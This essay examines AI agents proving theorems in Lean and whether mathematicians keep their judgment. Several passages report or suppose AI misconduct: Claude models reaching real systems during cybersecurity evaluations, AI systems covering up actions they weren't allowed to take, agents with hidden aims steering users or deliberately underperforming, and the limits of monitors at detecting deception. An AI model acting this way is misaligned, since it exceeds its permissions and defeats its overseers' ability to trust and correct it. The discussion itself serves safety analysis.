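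That extra support is important because the training rewards only the match between h and ĥ, and doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they measured, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into one linear map for each layer. If a model is given 3 × 4 + 5 and writes only 17, the lens would ideally still show 12 at some layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and drops the groups that give poor readings. This version finds such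 intermediate values more reliably, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

If a tool like this showed the idea of "any number of terms" while the model was writing the four-number lemma, the user would have some reason to expect lemmas for eight and sixteen numbers next. This would be weak evidence on its own, because a model trained on text about Cauchy's proof may well represent the general theorem whenever the four-number case comes up, whether or not it is working toward that theorem.

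The people who build these tools are cautious about them. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move from full reverse-engineering to practical problems.

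*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects the argument that internal activity must be more trustworthy than text because a deceptive model can write anything it likes but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. The paper's author used to accept this argument but now objects that it treats the flaws of outside observation as fatal while assuming that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. This objection seems right, and the autoencoder is a good example, since its users read text that another copy of the model wrote.

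### Looking for an agenda in behaviour

Researchers can also look for a longer agenda by comparing what a model does over many tasks. Anthropic had to do this after Claude models in its cybersecurity evaluations reached real systems through the internet. Its early searches left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents.

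This worked because the researchers knew what kind of trace to look for. A tendency to favour one branch of mathematics would leave no equivalent of a web address, and every proof it influenced could look normal. It would show up only in comparisons, for example if a model kept choosing the same kind of lemma where people had chosen otherwise. Gyevnár and DeDeo made this sort of comparison when they replayed nine Lean projects, which could show that agents preferred to fill gaps but not why they did.

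*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious worry about future ones. Since then, Lindsey notes, AI systems including Claude have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents mean that mathematicians can't assume an agent will report everything it does, though they don't show that any model has a secret plan for mathematics.

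### Does it matter if the kernel checks everything?

There is a good case that the machine's aims don't matter. With a sound kernel and the usual precautions, a false statement won't pass, whatever the model is aiming at. Mathematicians don't ask about an author's motives before accepting a theorem, and many good proofs came from vanity or rivalry. The four-number lemma is equally true and useful whether the model suggested it to help the user, out of a habit from training, or as the first step towards sixteen numbers. A user who doesn't want to go further can stop at three.

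But this argument covers only whether the proved statements are true. A hidden aim could still affect what those statements mean, through a definition that nobody reads closely. It could also affect which route a proof takes. According to Xena, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem develops Fontaine theory, which studies certain symmetries of number systems, and part of Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal. Buzzard's more modern route, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Richard Taylor and others, leads to the same theorem but leaves different tools in Lean for the next project. Anthropic's agents were following a published exposition, but an agent with a hidden preference could make a similar choice, and Lean's checks would not reveal it.

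The kernel also can't detect an omission. If a model steered its user away from a promising lemma, or made only a weak attempt to prove it, Lean would report nothing unusual. An unproved lemma looks the same whether the mathematics was too hard or the model didn't try.

The kernel also does not check what an agent does outside the proof. An agent with a shell can delete files or try to reach other computers while it produces valid Lean, so the sandboxes and the command classifier in the second Fermat run were useful even though Lean checked every theorem.

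How much a hidden aim matters therefore depends on how much a person has fixed in advance. It matters very little when the user only wants to know whether a statement is true, somebody has read the statement's definitions, and the agent works in a secure sandbox. It matters much more in a shared library, where the agent's definitions and choice of proof route affect later work, and most of all when the agent also helps choose the targets.

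### Goals that people only partly understand

The sphere-packing, Fermat and classification projects don't fit DeDeo's prediction about partly transparent goals, because people chose the main theorem in each and knew what it meant. The August Fermat run comes closer, since people relied on the agents' estimates to set priorities. So does the trial of Lea, where a mathematician mostly confirmed the agent's proposals. Nobody needed to hide anything in either case. A busy person who approves a lemma because it compiles, without asking what it is for, is already working towards a goal they only partly understand.

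A target can also be obscure even when the machine's objective is completely public. DeDeo imagined users who search for proofs whose networks of dependencies have unusual or interesting structure. They could write down the exact score the program was maximizing, and a monitor could confirm that it was maximizing nothing else. The program might still return a theorem about an object nobody had thought of before. Its users would know exactly why the program had chosen the theorem but have no idea what the theorem was about.

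## Can mathematicians still judge what matters when they did not do the work?

In a 2023 essay, DeDeo warned that automation could produce theorems whose subject nobody understands. DeDeo also predicted that it will hide the experience of getting stuck, which mathematicians rely on to judge what is important, and cut short the mistakes that help them correct their ideas. DeDeo expected these experiences to become rarer and vaguer, but not to disappear, because mathematicians are too curious to give them up.

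### Getting stuck

Mathematicians tend to value a result that links many questions they already care about. DeDeo's example is the Langlands program, an attempt to connect number theory with geometry. DeDeo has heard that it is deeply important, but only from people who have worked on it, and compares repeating their verdict to praising the prose of a book one hasn't read. To know that theorem A matters to theorem B, somebody has to try to prove B, get stuck, and find that A removes the obstacle. Nobody can take away a theorem to see how mathematics works without it, the way scientists can often take away a cause to test its effect.

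The inequality between the means shows what getting stuck can teach. For three numbers there is a direct proof. If the numbers are x³, y³ and z³, the inequality follows from the identity

x³ + y³ + z³ − 3xyz = ½(x + y + z)((x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²),

because the right-hand side is never negative. Someone who then tries five numbers will look for a similar identity and probably give up. Cauchy's method gets past this point by proving the case of eight numbers and filling the three spare places with copies of the mean. A person who has been stuck knows what the method is good for. A person who has only read the finished proof may wonder why it mentions eight numbers at all.

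DeDeo assumed that machines don't get stuck and "simply grind through a mechanical process". That was a fair description of older provers, but the agents of 2026 abandon plans, refute their own lemmas and write notes about what failed. A record of their difficulties therefore often exists, but it is usually far too long to read. It also shows what was hard for a model, and what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, or vice versa.

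One could instead try to measure importance from the finished proof. DeDeo mentions betweenness centrality, a score network scientists use to find points that many routes pass through. Suppose three basic facts lead to a lemma L, which leads to two theorems. All 3 × 2 = 6 routes from a fact to a theorem pass through L, so L scores 6. If an agent writes L out twice, once for each theorem, each copy scores 3, although the mathematics is the same. The agents behind Anthropic's August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem duplicated many lemmas, so scores like this would depend heavily on how the agents organized their work. DeDeo calls the extreme case "zombie mathematics", in which people celebrate a theorem for its score.

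The difficulty of a proof is not a reliable measure of what matters either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that he ranks second among his own results. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, but the creative work left him too drained to prepare the paper for publication.

*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that proving a hard theorem used to settle most questions about direction and significance, but no longer does because of AI. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, was writing after AI results that included proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. He argues that mathematicians are still relevant because years of doing mathematics gave them the judgment they now need, and a machine can't decide what matters to them. But he adds that the community's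 judgment is credible only if plenty of people are still actively doing mathematics. His argument is therefore more reassuring for people who trained before 2026 than for their students.

### Being wrong

DeDeo's forecast about error is based on how people learn. When an expectation from their mental model fails, they turn their attention to what the model got wrong. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, borrows a simple example from a book by Bessis. People who try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points fail, and the failure convinces them that no such line exists.

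Lean rejects a false step as soon as the user enters it, whereas on paper a mathematician can keep working with a wrong idea long enough for it to be useful. A reviewer of DeDeo's essay described assuming that an object with doubtful properties exists, working out the interesting part of the argument, and correcting the object once its purpose was clear. In 1924 Solomon Lefschetz published an incorrect proof that helped found a field.

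Lean is more tolerant than DeDeo suggests. A user can state a false lemma, write `sorry` in place of its proof and build on it, which allows much of what the reviewer described. One agent on Prove2Me did this by accident, and its false lemma led to a correct one. But a person would have had to read the exchange to learn from the mistake.

Taylor gives an example in which Lean leaves people freer to make mistakes. Taylor writes that a typical paper of over 100 pages on partial differential equations has five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together at the end. If each of six parts had a 90% chance of being right, the whole paper would have only a 53% chance. Taylor and colleagues therefore formalize parts along the way as "checkpoints", which lets them take bigger risks with the rest.

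Other mathematicians now spend time looking for a machine's mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising AI-written argument, and then reading it critically. Idrissi doesn't treat agreement among the models as decisive, because their errors aren't independent. According to Xena, a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code. Looking for such errors exercises a mathematician's scepticism, but finding one in someone else's argument isn't quite the same as discovering that one's own understanding was wrong.

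### The Navier–Stokes proof

DeDeo's third forecast is that people will be able to produce truths faster than they can work out what those truths are about. The best-known test began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published its proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down, along with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours, and that the proof covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. The first two follow-up papers assumed the result without checking the proof.

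*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) makes the strongest case for worry. Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, wrote soon after the announcement that nobody was publicly known to have read all 166 pages. The Lean version had 616,000 lines. The essay distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which establishes only that it is true. Earlier computer proofs had provided both. In the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, a computer checked nearly two thousand cases, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it.

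Other mathematicians had the same difficulty with OpenAI's paper. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans".

People have since made considerable progress. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote one part of the argument in what they call a "readable and accessible version", with a new model that explains the innermost region of the flow more clearly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the rest. The central idea turns out to be explainable. The equations are

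∂ₜu + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f the outside force. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a flow around an axis that concentrates and speeds up as time t approaches 1, so that it nearly satisfies the equations without a force.
2. Calculate the error. Part of it fades faster than any power of 1 − t, which makes it harmless.
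3. Cancel the larger part with rapid pulses.
4. Let f be whatever error remains, which is smooth even at t = 1.

Step 3 works because the term (u·∇)u multiplies velocities together. The pulses go back and forth and average to zero, but a product of oscillations can have a nonzero average. For example, cos θ averages 0 over a full cycle, while cos² θ averages ½. Pulses of the right size and direction can therefore have a steady effect that cancels the error.

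In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) went further, with a self-contained proof that simplifies both the flow and the pulses. The proof uses two of OpenAI's ideas and is still more than 110 pages long. So mathematicians could read and understand the September paper, although it went unread for a time.

Gamburd, who anticipated this possibility, writes that people could presumably still read OpenAI's proof, and worries most about later proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. Gamburd expects these soon because the proof checker's verdict is the most important reward in training, and nothing in training favours readable proofs over unreadable ones. This description of the incentive is plausible, though developers publish too little about their training to confirm it. Even if it is correct, proofs need not become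 unreadable, because nothing rewards obscurity either, and a later model can rewrite an obscure proof, as Claude did for the Unique Games Conjecture.

The Navier–Stokes proof may also have been easier to recover than future ones will be. Gamburd points out that the agents built on a human research program, in which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had constructed similar breakdowns by hand for simpler equations. Gamburd also cites the mathematician Peter Sarnak, who has proposed a harder test in which a prover must settle the Ramanujan conjecture without outside data or theory. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, but writes that if it succeeded, mathematicians might know that important statements were true without understanding why.

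### Too much to read

Even readable proofs take time to understand. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it. They made the same argument with Alan Perlis in 1979. They now say that OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems will require more human attention than is available.

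A rough calculation supports them. Lei and Ren needed about two months to get from OpenAI's announcement to a simplified proof. If two people spent two months on each of the 372 problems, the work would take 124 person-years. The Navier–Stokes paper was probably harder than most, so the true figure should be lower. Mathematicians would still have to decide which papers are worth their time before understanding them.

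DeMillo and Lipton go too far in calling the release a collection of "dead logical artifacts". Lei and Ren's work began with a machine's proof, and it is the kind of social process DeMillo and Lipton have in mind. Mathematicians have also built on OpenAI's earlier result about unit distances. Aaronson expects them to build on the October papers too, if the relevant experts come to understand the new ideas.

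Friedman's separate objection is that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does believe such theorems, but doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them. The objection is partly right, because few people can inspect the kernel themselves. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check or use a different kernel, so Lean is an authority unusually open to checking. Mathematicians also often rely on theorems they haven't read. Gamburd compares this to holding a promissory note, which is acceptable as long as someone with the training could redeem it by reading the proof.

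How much is lost also depends on what people want from mathematics. Hales most values its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a Lean certificate provides much of both. But DeDeo's forecast is about the importance of results, which no certificate measures.

### Who learns from a formal proof?

The Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, that writing formal proofs by hand produces understanding. The published version of an argument rarely suits a proof assistant. It may be written at the wrong level of generality, or its main idea may be hidden in a long calculation, or a common pattern in several similar passages. Someone who formalizes it has to notice these problems and decide how to fix them, and the finished code records what they understood.

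The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Commelin led, is good evidence for this. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), about 18 months of work led to a simpler proof and helped Scholze understand the structure of the argument better.

But Nuccio writes that this kind of formalization has very little to do with AI. If the understanding comes from deciding how to write the proof, people who leave those decisions to an agent will miss much of it. Taylor's account of three ways to use Lean supports this reading.

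| Way of working | What the person does | What Taylor thinks it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, to Mathlib's standard | Chooses the statement, the proof and a reusable form | Perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem |
| Semi-autoformalization | Guides the definitions and statements | Exploring the overall shape of a proof or a field |
| Autoformalization | Gives little input | Checking quickly that a theorem is correct |

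After only about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check that a model had formalized his papers correctly. But he had written those papers, so he already knew what mattered in them.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is more optimistic about reading proofs that someone else has formalized. In *Lean*, slides from an April 2026 talk, de Moura calls formal mathematics a medium of communication. Readers can click through to definitions, trace what depends on what, and ask an AI system to explain a proof in ordinary language. These tools make it much easier to see why a particular step holds, but they help less with finding the few steps among 616,000 lines that contain the main idea. Finding those steps took Lei and Ren weeks of work.

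### Glitches

DeDeo's essay ends with a more hopeful forecast. Video game players look for glitches, cases where the rules work as programmed but produce something the designers never intended. In one game, the chain of a playground swing can launch a player into the sky. DeDeo imagines mathematicians searching their own definitions for similar surprises, perhaps by fuzzing, a computer security method of trying huge numbers of random inputs.

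Unlike a bug in Lean's kernel, a glitch is a real, though surprising, consequence of the definitions. Mathematics had famous examples long before computers. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. The definition of a continuous curve allowed it, although hardly anyone had expected a curve to have area.

By late 2026, machines had found many minor glitches. For example, the agent h1 disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture by finding an unintended consequence of a missing hypothesis. Tools such as quickcheck already search for false lemmas in much the same way as fuzzing. In these cases people just repair the statement. DeDeo meant something more like Peano's curve, a consequence worth keeping because it teaches people about their own concepts.

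A search program can't tell by itself whether a surprising result is a real discovery, like the Peano curve, or a typing error. Someone must have expected a different result and must then decide whether to change the definition or the expectation. Searching for glitches could give mathematicians a new way to be wrong, as DeDeo hoped, but it depends on the same mental models that are at risk according to the other forecasts.

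### What happens to skill

Jeremy Avigad shares some of DeDeo's concerns but is more confident about the outcome. In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026), he predicted that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can. He urged mathematicians to "own" the technology by shaping it to their purposes, and to make sure students still acquire core intuitions.

Avigad returned to the subject in September in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026). The mathematicians he talks to seem to worry less about losing their jobs than about how it will feel to do mathematics. He writes that it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. This is close to DeDeo's forecast about getting stuck, except that here people could still struggle but lose the motivation to do so.

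Avigad rejects the assumption that AI for mathematics simply means asking machines to prove theorems. He also recalls that in 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel feared the trend towards abstraction would destroy mathematics by the end of the century. Siegel was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of decline. But the comparison with AI is limited, because people who adopted abstract methods still had to work out their own proofs.

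Mathematicians' reports from 2026 differ. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, Arpan Sadhukhan says that papers written with substantial AI assistance felt different to work on, and he fears that fewer people will be motivated to understand new results. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the same site, András Juhász of Oxford wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

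These first-hand accounts are good evidence of how the work feels, but they can't show whether anyone's judgment has become worse. Even the controlled experiment by Collins and colleagues measured only whether seven people produced correct Lean proofs with AI, not what they learned.

In a 2023 field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48%. On a later exam without the chatbot, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the gap on the exam. The students were learning standard material with a model that is now old, so the results are weak evidence about researchers. But they show that AI help can improve students' work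 while weakening their skills, and that the effect depends on how the tool is designed.

To test researchers in a similar way, one would need a clear idea of what to measure. *Mathematical understanding* argues that understanding consists of abilities to think and reason mathematically. On that view, if researchers had used an agent to produce a proof, one could ask them to adapt it to a new case, find an error planted in it, or say which lemma they would keep if they had to rebuild the argument. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) similarly propose that hiring should depend more on talks, discussion and oral examination and less on papers alone.

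### Approving a plan and directing one

How well mathematicians judge importance affects how much control they have over a project, because directing it takes more than accepting correct steps. Lean can check the steps but can't rank the options, so someone has to decide which lemma should get the next week of computing, when to give up on an approach, and whether a more general version is worth the extra work.

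Suppose a model again proposes the lemma about four numbers as a step towards the inequality for three. A user who has never worked on the problem can ask for a sketch, see that Lean accepts it, and approve. This user could also reject the lemma, but couldn't suggest something better. A user who has worked on the problem can object that the identity for three numbers makes the lemma unnecessary, and suggest using the identity instead. That user might still tell the model to prove the lemma if the project will later need five numbers, and to skip it otherwise.

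People who lack this experience can rely on testimony from others. DeDeo accepts that committees do this when they award grants and prizes, and the leader of a large project can't work through every part of it. Normally the testimony comes from someone who has struggled with the problem, but in the August Fermat run some of it came from the agents, whose estimates of difficulty were sometimes far too high. A leader with no independent sense of the mathematics would find it hard to notice such a mistake in advance, and even harder to notice if the agents had misjudged which parts were worth doing.
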